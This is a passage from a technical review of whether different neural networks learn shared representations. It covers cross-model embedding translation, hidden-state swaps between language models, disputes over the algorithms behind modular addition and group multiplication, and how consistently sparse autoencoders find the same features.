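| Built on different models (14 directions) | 0.82–1.00 | 0.00 | 0.01–0.60 | 0.00 |

Accuracy remained high on tweets for most directions but fell sharply on hospital records, where the median accuracy for encoders built on different models was about 0.13. That is still far above chance, but for four of the six BERT directions, translation gave worse matches than using the original embeddings. The encoders may organize medical text differently, or the translators may have learned a map that works well only near their training data. Fitting a map to matching medical records would help distinguish these explanations.

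The average cosine similarity between translated and true embeddings barely reflects this failure. For translation from the Granite to the GTE encoder, it fell only from 0.87 on Wikipedia text to 0.85 on medical records, while top-1 accuracy fell from 0.95 to 0.08. If all of an encoder's embeddings share a large component, cosine similarity can stay high even when the matches are wrong.

Training was also unstable. Jha and colleagues used the best of several runs for their main results and reported success rates separately. Within a fixed training budget, 14 of 15 runs with related encoders reached at least 80% accuracy, compared with only 3 of 15 with unrelated encoders. One good run is enough to show that a translation exists, but someone without matching texts would need another way to identify that run.

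Translation was less accurate for CLIP's embeddings of text. Accuracy ranged from 0.00 to 0.35 when translating into CLIP's space and from 0.00 to 0.72 when translating out of it. CLIP was trained on images as well as text, so this fits the earlier surveys, in which different kinds of models had less similar representations. Jha and colleagues also translated captions from Granite into CLIP's space and used them to search 5,000 images. The right image was among the top 16 for 23% of captions, compared with 75% when CLIP embedded the captions itself. Random guessing would achieve about 0.3%, so some structure carried over to images even though the translator was trained only on text.

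### A simpler translator

The networks in vec2vec can bend and stretch the space of embeddings. *mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) shows that this flexibility is mostly unnecessary. It learns a linear map close to a rotation, again without matching texts.

The method starts by grouping each encoder's embeddings into about 20 clusters. It then matches clusters across the encoders by comparing how similar the clusters are to each other within each encoder. Suppose one encoder has clusters for sport, cooking and law, with similarities of 0.5 between sport and cooking, 0.3 between sport and law, and 0.1 between cooking and law. The other encoder has clusters P, Q and R, with similarities of 0.52 between Q and R, 0.28 between P and Q, and 0.12 between P and R. The best match pairs P with law, Q with sport and R with cooking, even though the two encoders embedded no texts in common.

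Dar repeats this matching 30 times to reduce the effect of mistakes. The matched cluster centers then serve as landmarks. For example, if a text is close to the sport center and far from the law center in one space, the method pairs it with the average of 50 texts in similar positions in the other. The method then fits a rotation to these rough pairs, uses the rotation to find better pairs, and repeats these steps.

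On the same 20 directions, top-1 accuracy averaged over three runs was between 0.96 and 1.00. The method needed 60,000 sentences and less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, whereas vec2vec took one to seven days on a graphics processor. For one pair of encoders, it occasionally settled on a worse solution with about 90% accuracy. The experiment used only Natural Questions, so it doesn't show whether a linear map would do better on medical records.

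This result strengthens the evidence for a shared geometry. A rotation cannot create or rearrange clusters, so if it matches individual texts, most of the required structure must already exist in both spaces. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) reports a similar result for language models that each learned a single language. A sentence's representation in one model retrieved its translation in another 0.2% of the time with no map and 88.7% of the time with a rotation. More flexible maps brought the representations closer together on average but retrieved fewer correct translations.

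### Replacing Germany with France

In *Plato's Key*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) at Stanford tested whether one model can use another's representation to complete a fact, which matching their embeddings doesn't show. For example, a language model, the recipient, reads "The capital of Germany is". The researchers replace its hidden state at "Germany" with a converted copy of another model's hidden state at "France". If the recipient then answers "Paris", the representation has transferred.

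The conversion is a rotation with a single scale factor:

$$\hat z_B=\mu_B+s\,R\,(z_A-\mu_A).$$

Here $z_A$ is the donor's state for France, and $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the donor's and recipient's average states for the subjects of the training facts. The formula takes France's offset from the donor's average, rotates it with $R$, scales it by $s$ and adds it to the recipient's average. For a two-dimensional example, suppose the donor's average is (1, 1), France is at (3, 1), the rotation is a quarter turn counterclockwise, the scale is 2 and the recipient's average is (0, 5). Rotating the offset (2, 0) gives (0, 2), scaling that gives (0, 4), and adding the recipient's average gives the converted state, (0, 9).

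Both $R$ and $s$ come directly from matching training facts, with no gradual training. If the columns of $\tilde Z_A$ and $\tilde Z_B$ hold the two models' states minus their averages, then

$$\tilde Z_B\tilde Z_A^\top=U\Sigma V^\top,\qquad R=UV^\top,\qquad s=\frac{\|\tilde Z_B\|_F}{\|\tilde Z_A\|_F},$$

where the first equation is the singular value decomposition. $R$ is the rotation, possibly with a reflection, that best lines up the two sets of states. When the models have different widths, a closely related map takes its place.

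Cheng and colleagues tested 20 pairs drawn from 12 models in eight families, with 1.5 to 27 billion parameters. They used 8,800 facts of 16 kinds, such as capitals and authors, and tested each pair on subjects not used to fit the map. The recipient gave the donor's answer in a median of 41% of swaps (34% to 46% across pairs). Swapping in the recipient's *own* state for France succeeded in a median of 55%, so much of the shortfall comes from the swap itself. Controls, including random rotations and rotations fitted to shuffled facts, never exceeded 2.2%. These controls matter because a rotation in 4,096 dimensions has more than eight million degrees of freedom.

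Maps more flexible than a rotation rarely did better. Ridge regression, which can fit any linear map but penalizes large weights, did significantly better than the rotation in one pair and worse in 11. A small trained neural network also did significantly better in one pair and worse in 11. The linear identifiability theorem would allow arbitrary stretching between two models, so the success of a rotation suggests more agreement than the theorem guarantees. Chaining two rotations to go from one model to another through a third kept a median of 99% of the direct rotation's accuracy.

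The objection to stitching is weaker here because the rotation is fitted to the models' states rather than to the recipient's answers, and each success requires a particular answer about a new subject. But the researchers chose which layers to swap by testing which gave the best transfer on a separate set of facts, so the 41% applies to the best layers they found, not to the models' layers in general.

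They also used only facts that both models could recall. This makes the test fair, since a recipient that can't recall the capital of France may fail even with a perfect representation of France. But it leaves open what was transferred. Cheng and colleagues think the donor's state lets the recipient look up "Paris" in its own weights. If the donor was given the prompt "The capital of France is", though, its state at "France" might already contain part of the answer. The transfer rate alone can't distinguish these possibilities, because both models can recall the answer. Testing facts that only the donor can recall would help, since a recipient that answered correctly must have received the answer from the donor.

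*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* provides related evidence from steering, or adding a vector to a model's activations to change its output. Vectors moved between models by a rotation had 81–92% of the effect of vectors moved by the best linear map. In some cases, though, vectors moved by either method had only part of the effect of the receiving model's own vector.

### Similar representations with little effect on answers

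Usama and Chang (2026) are more skeptical. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, they compare language models on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness, and argue that similar representations do not lead to similar reasoning.

The researchers trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to predict from one model's activations whether it would answer correctly, then applied the probe to another model. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome, so the models share only a little of this information. When the researchers removed the part of each model's activations that best predicted correctness, only 1.5% of answers changed. That test used the five problems that all 14 models in the main group solved. With 224 problems that at least ten models solved, 5.5% of answers changed.

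Shared representations in general may still affect models' answers, despite these small effects. Information about whether an answer is right can be separate from the information that produces it, so removing the first can leave the answer unchanged. The removed part may also have been tiny, since a linear probe for a yes-or-no question has only one direction. When Usama and Chang switched off single attention heads, the most important head in each model changed 20–63% of answers. This intervention is much cruder, but it shows that the answers did depend on the models' internal states.

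Their other results challenge the Platonic hypothesis more strongly. CKA between models averaged 0.875 in the layers before the probe could predict correctness and only 0.274 in the layers after. Models were also more alike on problems that most of them failed (0.897) than on problems that most of them solved (0.830), although mathematics showed the reverse. Untrained models were *more* alike than trained ones (0.864 against 0.612). Ordinary CKA is unreliable with 800 inputs and thousands of units, but neighbor overlap, whose chance level here is below 0.01, was also higher for untrained models (0.592 against 0.435). Some of the agreement between language models must therefore come from their architecture and the text of the problems rather than from learning.

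### Do the results conflict?

Cheng and colleagues replace a subject's representation and leave the recipient's later layers to produce the answer. These swaps can work despite low CKA in the late layers if models represent subjects similarly but process them differently afterward. A swap also tests whether a representation helps a model answer a question, which a similarity score does not. The untrained models, for example, are very similar to one another, but none of them can name the capital of France.

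Usama and Chang conclude that most of the similarity between models plays no causal role in generating answers. The France experiment is a counterexample for factual recall, since a state from one model, after only a rotation and rescaling, often determines another model's answer. Their conclusion could still hold for reasoning, because a math problem can take many dependent steps, while recalling a capital takes a single lookup.

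Combining the two methods in one experiment could narrow the disagreement. Researchers could swap an intermediate result between models that are solving the same kind of problem, such as replacing a subtotal of 12 with another model's subtotal of 15, and check whether the recipient's final answer changes to match. Doing this at every layer, instead of only the best one, would show where the models stop being interchangeable.

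## Small networks whose algorithms have been worked out

Swapping a state between two language models can show that the models can share it, but not what algorithm uses it. Algorithms are much easier to work out in small networks trained on a mathematical task, because researchers know the right output for every input, can train hundreds of copies from different seeds, and can inspect every weight. They can also tell whether a network has learned the rule or memorized examples. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026), for instance, trains networks to combine two reorderings of five objects. There are 120 reorderings and 14,400 pairs of them, and the networks train on 40% of the pairs. The other 8,640 pairs combine the same reorderings in new ways, so a network can get them right only by learning how reorderings combine.

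Even under these conditions, research groups have examined the same kind of network and described different algorithms.

### Adding with waves

Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock. Modulo 5, the sum of 3 and 4 is 2, because 7 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. A network that adds modulo $p$ receives two numbers $a$ and $b$ between 0 and $p-1$, scores every possible answer $c$, and picks the one with the highest score.

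Chughtai and colleagues built on earlier work by Nanda and colleagues, who found that a small transformer trained modulo 113 computes its scores from waves. For a whole number $k$, the frequency, the score is

$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}\right).$$

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 at zero and after every full turn, so for a prime $p$ the score peaks only at the right answer. With $p=5$, $a=3$ and $b=4$, the scores are:

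| Answer $c$ | $k=1$ | $k=2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.50 |

With either frequency alone, 2 scores highest, with a lead of 0.69 over the highest-scoring wrong answer. The highest-scoring wrong answers differ between the two frequencies, so adding the scores widens the lead to 2.5. The wider lead matters more for larger $p$. Networks usually learn several frequencies, and at $p=59$ a single one gives a lead of only about 0.006, which a little noise could erase.

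The network has to compute these scores from $a$ and $b$ separately. It stores each number as a point on a circle, $(\cos wa, \sin wa)$ with $w=2\pi k/p$, and can then use the identity

$$\cos(w(a+b))=\cos wa\cos wb-\sin wa\sin wb,$$

along with a similar one for the sine. The output weights turn the resulting cosine and sine into a score for each $c$.

The frequencies a network ends up with depend on its random seed. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports that each neuron in a two-layer network loses all but one frequency during training. A calculation in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) suggests how the starting weights determine which frequency remains. To a first approximation, training pushes a neuron's output weights toward each frequency in proportion to the square of that frequency's strength in the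 input weights, so a frequency that starts out twice as strong gets four times the push.

### Matrices or cosets

Modular addition is one example of a group, a set of elements that can be combined and undone. The 120 reorderings of five objects form another, called $S_5$. Chughtai and colleagues proposed a single algorithm for all finite groups. It gives every element a matrix, chosen so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining the two elements. (Mathematicians call this a representation, which is unrelated to a network's representation of an input.) The network looks up the matrices for $a$ and $b$, multiplies them, and scores each $c$ by the trace, or sum of the diagonal entries, of

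$$M(a)\,M(b)\,M(c)^{-1}.$$

The trace is largest when this product is the identity matrix, which happens when $c$ is the right answer. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations of a plane, and the trace is twice the wave score.

$S_5$ has six basic sets of matrices that a network can use, excluding the trivial one. Across 50 seeds, networks most often used the set of 1×1 matrices and one of the two 4×4 sets. Some used 5×5 matrices, and none used the 6×6 set. The number of sets each network used also varied, and transformers used fewer than simpler networks, despite having more parameters. Chughtai and colleagues had expected networks to use the smallest matrices that could solve the task, but networks only tended to do so. These results are the basis for their claim that weak universality holds but strong universality does not.

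In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated this setup and disputed the proposed algorithm. They found no sign that the networks multiplied matrices, except in the 1×1 case, where this amounts to multiplying 1 and −1.

Their alternative is easiest to follow with five cards and two shuffles. The first shuffle moves card 5 to some slot, and the second moves the card in some slot to the top. If the two slots are the same, card 5 ends up on top. A typical neuron adds two numbers, one for each shuffle. The five possible slots have the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 for one shuffle and the same values with opposite signs for the other, so the total is zero exactly when the slots match. The ReLU also turns negative totals into zero, but a second neuron with all its signs reversed gives a positive output in those cases. If both neurons output zero, card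 5 must be on top. Twenty-five such checks, one for each card and position, are enough to identify the final order. The reorderings that put card 5 on top form a coset, and over 99% of the neurons in the trained networks showed some concentration on cosets.

Stander and colleagues tested this account by altering 128 trained networks. Reversing the signs for both shuffles left accuracy at 100%, while reversing them for only one cut it to zero. Replacing the ReLU with an absolute value, which lets one neuron detect every mismatch, lowered the average loss from about $2\times10^{-6}$ to $4\times10^{-13}$, which the matrix account does not predict. They also showed that a network that counts shared cosets produces scores that correlate with the matrix traces, so the score pattern that had looked like convincing evidence for the matrix account fits both algorithms.

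In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found structure that both research groups had missed. The weights contain a small set of vectors, and the matrices reorder these vectors. For reorderings of four objects, the vectors can be the corners of a tetrahedron. Each matrix rotates or reflects the tetrahedron onto itself, and the matrices that send one given corner to another form a coset.

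Merging two explanations could produce a vaguer one, so Wu and colleagues tested whether theirs could prove anything about a network's accuracy. Their program uses the explanation to build an idealized copy of a trained network, then bounds how far the real network's scores can be from the copy's. If the copy gets an input right by a margin larger than the possible error, the real network must get it right too. A wrong or incomplete explanation gives a poor copy and therefore a weak guarantee. For $S_5$, the program guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks and ran three times as fast as testing every input. For the other 55%, either the explanation leaves something out or the bounds are too loose. Wu and colleagues could get no useful guarantee from either earlier explanation alone.

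### Clocks and pizzas

There was a similar dispute over modular addition. To use the identity for $\cos(w(a+b))$, a network must multiply a number that depends on $a$ by one that depends on $b$. Attention makes this possible, so *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared ordinary transformers with transformers with attention fixed at a constant. Both learned to add modulo 59. The ordinary transformers seemed to use the method above, called the Clock, but the others seemed to use a different one, called the Pizza.

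The Pizza method averages the two numbers' points on the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint between 3 and 5 lies toward 4, and the midpoint between 9 and 11 lies in the opposite direction, toward 10. Both pairs add up to 8 modulo 12, and every pair with that sum has its midpoint on the line through 4 and 10, so the line gives the answer. The method fails for numbers opposite each other on the clock, because their midpoint is always the center. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10.

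The Pizza score is therefore the Clock score times the midpoint's distance from the center:

$$\left|\cos\left(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

With $p=5$ and $k=1$, 3 + 4 and 0 + 2 both equal 2 modulo 5, but the right answer gets a score of 0.81 for the first sum and only 0.31 for the second. The Clock gives it a score of 1 for both.

When Zhong and colleagues reduced a constant-attention network to a single circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula about 75%. They also measured gradient symmetricity, which is how similarly a score responds to small changes in the embeddings of $a$ and $b$. The Pizza method treats the two embeddings alike, whereas the multiplication in the Clock method generally does not. Gradient symmetricity was 99% in the constant-attention network and 33% in the ordinary one. As they increased the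 share of learned attention, networks switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock.

Many networks fitted neither description. By a strict criterion, the embeddings formed circles in only 34% of the one-layer transformers and 6–12% of those with two to four layers. In some of the others, the embeddings formed lines or three-dimensional curves, which the researchers left for later study.

Two papers from 2025 argue that the Clock and the Pizza are really the same. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) compares both with the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. A prime modulus such as 59 can't be split into smaller factors this way, but a neuron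 tuned to one frequency still narrows the answer to a rough set of candidates, and several frequencies together identify it.

This description leaves many details open, including which frequencies a network uses and how it combines $a$ and $b$, but it predicts that the number of frequencies should grow with the logarithm of the modulus. By one of the paper's theorems, five random frequencies at a modulus of 59 give at least a 90% chance that every wrong answer scores at least a tenth lower than the right one. At a modulus of 5,900, nine frequencies are enough. In Clock transformers, Pizza transformers and simpler networks, the number of frequencies closely followed a logarithmic curve. One-layer networks without learned embeddings are an exception, since they learn every available frequency. The curve is good evidence that the networks add up waves, but it can't show whether the Clock and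 the Pizza are one algorithm, because the theorem concerns only the final scores.

### A common shape or a wider description

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, make a stronger claim about what happens inside. They start from the finding that most first-layer neurons compute

$$\cos(wa+\phi_L)+\cos(wb+\phi_R)$$

before the ReLU. The phases $\phi_L$ and $\phi_R$ determine which values of $a$ and $b$ excite the neuron most. Now take all the neurons that share one frequency and record their values for every pair $(a,b)$. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues prove that if each neuron's two phases are equal, these records form a flat disc, the same one that the Pizza midpoints fill. If the phases are independent, the records form a torus, the surface of a doughnut, in four dimensions.

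They trained 703 networks of each of four designs. Both kinds of transformer and a simple network that adds the two embeddings had nearly equal phases and formed discs. Only the design that received the embeddings side by side formed a torus. A Clock transformer that Zhong's group had released also formed a disc, with two directions capturing more than 99% of the variation. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally, and that all four designs implement the same map from a torus to a circle.

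The result for the transformers looks like a real discovery. Equal phases are a narrow condition. The side-by-side network did not meet it, and the Clock transformers could have failed too. Zhong's group had not noticed the resemblance.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues point out that the disc is a linear projection of the torus, and they suggest that universality might mean that networks learn either the torus or projections of it. But any neuron that fits their formula, whatever its phases, computes a weighted sum of $\cos wa$, $\sin wa$, $\cos wb$ and $\sin wb$, and those four numbers are the coordinates of the torus. Any set of such neurons is therefore a projection of the torus, even one that flattens it to a line. If the neurons fit the formula, no result could contradict this claim, so including the torus only broadens the description.

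The formula does not fit a neuron that computes $\cos(w(a+b))$ before its ReLU, because the formula is a sum and this term, which defines the Clock, expands into products. In an appendix, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report that a few neurons in the ordinary transformers contain such a term in addition to the usual sum. The two kinds of transformer also still differ in gradient symmetricity. On a measure of distance between distributions that runs from 0 to about 1.4, they are 0.775 apart in gradient symmetricity, compared with 0.034 in where their neurons respond most strongly.

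Interventions could help decide whether the difference matters. On a clock face, the disc puts 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 at the same point, while the torus keeps them apart. A network that relies on the disc should fail on opposite numbers when it has only one frequency left. Zhong and colleagues ran nearly this test. With one frequency, the constant-attention network's accuracy fell to zero for certain values of $a-b$, but the ordinary transformer's accuracy did not depend on $a-b$. With three frequencies, the constant-attention network scored 91.4% and the ordinary transformer 100%. If both rely on the same disc, something else must explain this gap, and the few neurons with a product term are an obvious candidate. Researchers could remove only that term from an ordinary transformer and repeat the test. If its accuracy then depended on $a-b$, the Clock would be a small but working part of the network,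 whereas no change would make the case for a single algorithm much stronger.

### Shared dynamics, different geometry

Recurrent networks read their input one step at a time and carry a hidden state from each step to the next. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues trained 2,880 of these networks on each of three tasks, varying the architecture, nonlinearity, size, weight penalty and seed. In one task, the network had to remember whether the latest signal on each of three inputs was +1 or −1, which gives eight possible combinations.

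The researchers compared the geometry of the networks' hidden states using CKA and a score based on the best linear match between the main directions of two networks. By both measures, networks clustered by architecture and nonlinearity. In a task of adding up a noisy signal, some trained networks resembled untrained networks more than they resembled trained ones with a different nonlinearity.

The networks were much more alike in their fixed points, the states where a network remains if no new signal arrives. In the memory task, a typical network had eight stable fixed points, roughly at the corners of a cube, and unstable ones in between that directed it from one memory to another. Maheswaranathan and colleagues drew each network as a graph of its fixed points, with links showing how likely the state was to move from one to another after a small nudge. These graphs were very similar across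 architectures, though in the adding task they still clustered by nonlinearity. The method can only compare networks with equal numbers of fixed points, so the researchers excluded those with a different number, which were under 10% of the total.

A graph ignores distances, so we should expect graphs to agree more than geometries do. A network storing eight combinations would also seem to need eight resting states. If so, we would learn about the task from the agreement, but little about the networks.

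Qian and Pehlevan found that the resting states are optional. They penalized networks for similarity to the usual solution, but excluded the activity that the output reads directly, because any two networks that solve the task must share it. On the memory task, the penalized networks kept all eight memories without stable fixed points.

They also used a version of the adding task in which a cue tells the network which of two signals to add up. They trained standard networks with ten seeds at each of four scales of starting weights, and all of them stored the running total as a position along a line of fixed points, with one line for each cue. The penalized networks oscillated instead, and the shape of the oscillation depended on the cue. These solutions sometimes outperformed the standard ones in conditions harder than those in training.

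Networks can therefore solve these tasks without fixed points, but ordinary training strongly favors solutions that use them. This makes the agreement among Maheswaranathan's networks more informative, because a network could have solved the memory task without matching the others. It also means that training networks from more random seeds is a poor way to find other solutions.

### One picture, two networks

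*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that give practically the same output for every input but work very differently inside. Each network takes a pixel's position and returns its color, so running it on all positions draws a picture, in this case a skull. Researchers can also draw each hidden neuron's activations as a picture to see how the network builds the image.

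One network that generates an image of a skull came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose images they liked and an evolutionary algorithm varied the networks that produced them. There was no target image. Kumar and colleagues rearranged this network into ordinary layers without changing what it computes. They then used SGD to train a second network, with the same layers but new random starting weights, to reproduce the skull.

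In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the copy, the hidden neurons show irregular patches, and the two halves match only at the output. Changing one weight in the evolved network alters the height of the mouth, and changing another makes the skull wink, but changing a weight in the copy usually just distorts the picture.

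Kumar and colleagues call the copy's internals a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network represents one idea, such as symmetry, in several disconnected pieces, and entangled because changing one thing also changes unrelated things. They hypothesize that conventional training tends to produce such representations, possibly including in large models.

The copy might contain the same structure in different coordinates, as ticket network B does. To check, the researchers examined principal components instead of individual neurons, and changed the weights in random directions instead of one at a time. The copy still looked disorganized and the evolved network still varied in meaningful ways, so a simple rotation probably doesn't explain the difference. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the result as a gap between two kinds of equivalence,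 since two networks can match on everything we observe and still respond differently when we intervene.

The skulls show that two networks can behave identically without sharing a structure, even when real search procedures produce both. The theorems on minimal solutions do not rule this out, because a network that represents one idea several times is not minimal. But the skulls are weak evidence against the universality hypothesis, which concerns networks trained in similar ways, because these two were produced very differently. The comparison also does not show whether several SGD copies would be fractured in the same way. Picbreeder may have favored orderly networks, because visitors could only keep choosing good images if small changes to a network produced recognizable variations. SGD trained the copy to match a single finished picture. A network trained on many different skulls might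 be more likely to learn symmetry.

For language models, Kumar and colleagues offer mostly behavioral evidence. GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three trials, but got the total wrong all three times when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. They take this as a sign that the model used different algorithms for the two questions. But a single addition circuit that sometimes received the wrong numbers could make the same mistakes. It would be more convincing to find separate circuits in a model that answers both questions correctly, and to show that disabling one leaves the other working.

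## Neurons and features that recur across models

Researchers have tried to work out the complete algorithm of networks that add numbers. Nobody can yet do that for a large language model, but researchers can look for parts that recur across models. The smallest candidate is the neuron, and the simplest test is to count how many neurons in one model have a counterpart in another model trained from a different random seed.

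### Universal neurons

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, ran this test on two sizes of GPT-2. They ran 100 million tokens of text through five copies of each size that differed only in their seed. For every neuron in the first copy, they found the neuron in each other copy whose activations correlated best with its own, then averaged the four correlations.

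Picking the best of tens of thousands of correlations inflates the result, so Gurnee and colleagues subtracted a baseline. They randomly mixed the neurons in each layer of the other copies, which is roughly a rotation of the layer, and again took the best correlation. The mixed layer contains the same information in arbitrary directions, so a neuron beats the baseline only if the other copy has a matching neuron, not just the same information somewhere in the layer. They called a neuron universal if its average correlation exceeded the baseline by more than 0.5, a threshold they admit has no principled basis. For example, with a baseline of 0.2, an average correlation of 0.8 would pass but 0.6 would not.

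In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) passed. The share was also 1.3% in Pythia-160M, another small language model, and 4.2% in GPT-2 small. Gurnee and colleagues chose copies with the same architecture and data because these should be the most alike, so models that differ in more than their seed probably share even fewer neurons.

The neurons that passed usually had a good match in all four other copies. They were inactive most of the time and occasionally very active, as expected of neurons that each detect a single thing, while the activations of other neurons mostly followed a bell curve. Many were easy to interpret. Some responded to one letter and to words that begin with it, one responded after a comma, and one was active in medical text. Others were notable for their effects. One made numbers between 1700 and 2050 less likely as the next token, and some switched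 off an attention head.

Vision models have similar units, which Dravid and colleagues named Rosetta neurons in 2023. Gurnee and colleagues cite that work as evidence that many neurons for objects, curves and other visual patterns recur across models.

One-to-one matching misses any feature that is spread over several neurons, so language models could share many features despite the low percentages.

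### More features than neurons

Most features may not have a neuron of their own. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting the features' directions overlap. This works if only a few features are active at a time.

Suppose a layer has two numbers but has to represent three features: French at (1, 0), legal text at (−0.5, 0.87) and dates at (−0.5, −0.87). These directions are 120 degrees apart. A later layer can read a feature by taking the inner product with its direction and applying a ReLU. For ordinary French text, the inner products are 1 for French and −0.5 for each of the others, and the ReLU turns the negative values into 0. A French contract without dates is at (0.5, 0.87), the sum of two directions, and gives 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The signal is weaker but still correct. If all three features are active, they cancel and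 the layer holds (0, 0). The second number helps represent both legal text and dates, so it has no single meaning.

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the separate directions. Its encoder turns a representation $x$ into a long list of activations $z_j$, none of them negative, and its decoder uses these to rebuild the representation from a dictionary of directions $d_j$:

$$\hat x=b+\sum_j z_j d_j.$$

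Training a sparse autoencoder minimizes $\|x-\hat x\|^2+\lambda\sum_j z_j$, where $x$ is the layer's activation vector, $\hat x$ is its reconstruction, and $z_j$ is the activation of the $j$th direction in the dictionary. The second term pushes most of the $z_j$ to zero. TopK designs drop this penalty and keep only the $k$ largest activations. The dictionary is usually much larger than the layer. One dictionary had 131,000 directions for a layer of 4,096 units. Researchers call each direction a feature, although it's still unclear how many of them the network itself uses.

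The penalty isn't always lowest for the right directions. Writing the French contract as French plus legal text gives a penalty of 2, because both activations are 1. But (0.5, 0.87) also has length 1, so a single direction for French legal text would reproduce it with a penalty of 1. If such texts are common, the autoencoder may learn this combined direction instead of one of the two separate ones.

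### Matching features between language models

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoder features in pairs of related models, such as the versions of Gemma 2 with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. They matched each feature in one model with the feature in the other whose activations on the same text correlated best with its own. They then tested whether the directions of the matched features were arranged similarly in both models.

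One similarity score, SVCCA, reduces each set of directions to its main dimensions, finds the linear combinations that correlate best across the two sets, and averages those correlations. The score was 0.70 for one pair of middle layers in the Gemma models, compared with 0.009 when the researchers paired the same features at random. Features about some individual topics were also arranged similarly across models. For 24 features about emotions in two Pythia models, the score was 0.83, compared with 0.15 for shuffled pairs. Features for countries in two Gemma models did not score clearly above chance.

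These scores cover a minority of the features, usually about 20%. Lan and colleagues dropped pairs that responded mostly to punctuation or spaces, pairs whose most activating tokens had no keyword in common, and pairs in which several features had the same partner. Comparison with random pairings shows that how the remaining features are paired matters, but it can't correct for how those features were selected.

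SVCCA is also a loose comparison, since it allows each set of directions to be stretched. A score based on the distances between features was only 0.195 for the same two layers, but still far above the 0.0004 for random pairs. Lan and colleagues conclude that some groups of features recur across models, while a notable share are specific to one autoencoder.

### One model, different autoencoders

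A feature with no match in another model might reflect a real difference between the two models or an accident of training the autoencoder. To tell these apart, Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order and changing only the random seed.

They paired the features of two autoencoders one to one, choosing the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They did this once with the encoders' directions and once with the decoders'. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner and a similarity of at least 0.7 both times.

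Autoencoders trained on Pythia with different seeds shared only 42% of their 32,768 features. For autoencoders with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Even with nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of one autoencoder's features appeared in none of the other eight.

Some of the unshared features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the feature paired with it in the other autoencoder responded to fragments inside longer words. A single training run therefore misses some meaningful features that another run would find.

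These results depended on how the autoencoders were designed and trained. Longer training increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries reduced it. The older ReLU design was more stable than TopK. Earlier studies of smaller ReLU autoencoders on GPT-2 had found that more than 90% of features were shared.

The directions may depend on the random seed partly because training doesn't move them far. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tracked one autoencoder's directions during training. After 10% of the training steps, reconstruction was already close to its final quality, but the directions' similarities to their random starting points still clustered near 0.8.

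A shared random seed can create matches between features by itself. Paulo and Belrose learned from researchers at DeepMind that every autoencoder in the company's public Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. They suspect that this helped another group match features between neighboring layers of Gemma 2.

#### The effect of more data

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, varied the amount of data and compared each autoencoder with one trained on 500 million tokens. They used Paulo and Belrose's definition of a shared feature. The results for Gemma 2 2B, with a ReLU design and with BatchTopK, a variant that applies the TopK limit to a whole batch of inputs, were:

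| Training tokens | Same partner, ReLU | Shared, ReLU | Same partner, BatchTopK | Shared, BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 76% | 28% | 67% | 2% |
| 25 million | 83% | 41% | 80% | 17% |
| 50 million | 85% | 47% | 83% | 29% |

"Same partner" means the encoder and decoder pairings agreed, regardless of how similar the directions were. Reconstruction came close to the 500-million-token result with much less data, and several other benchmark scores rose and fell without a clear trend. Two autoencoders can therefore perform about equally well while having mostly different features.

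The same-partner figures may be inflated. Ghosh and colleagues list three matched pairs, and in two of them the feature has the same position in both dictionaries. With thousands of positions, this would almost never happen by chance. The autoencoders probably started from the same random weights, which may explain some of the agreement. With different seeds, the strict figures could be lower too.

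Ghosh and colleagues also prove that autoencoders trained on different shares of the data converge on the same features as the data grow. The proof assumes that training reaches the best solution and that only one set of features achieves it. Nobody knows whether real activations meet the second condition.

#### Stable features and shared regions

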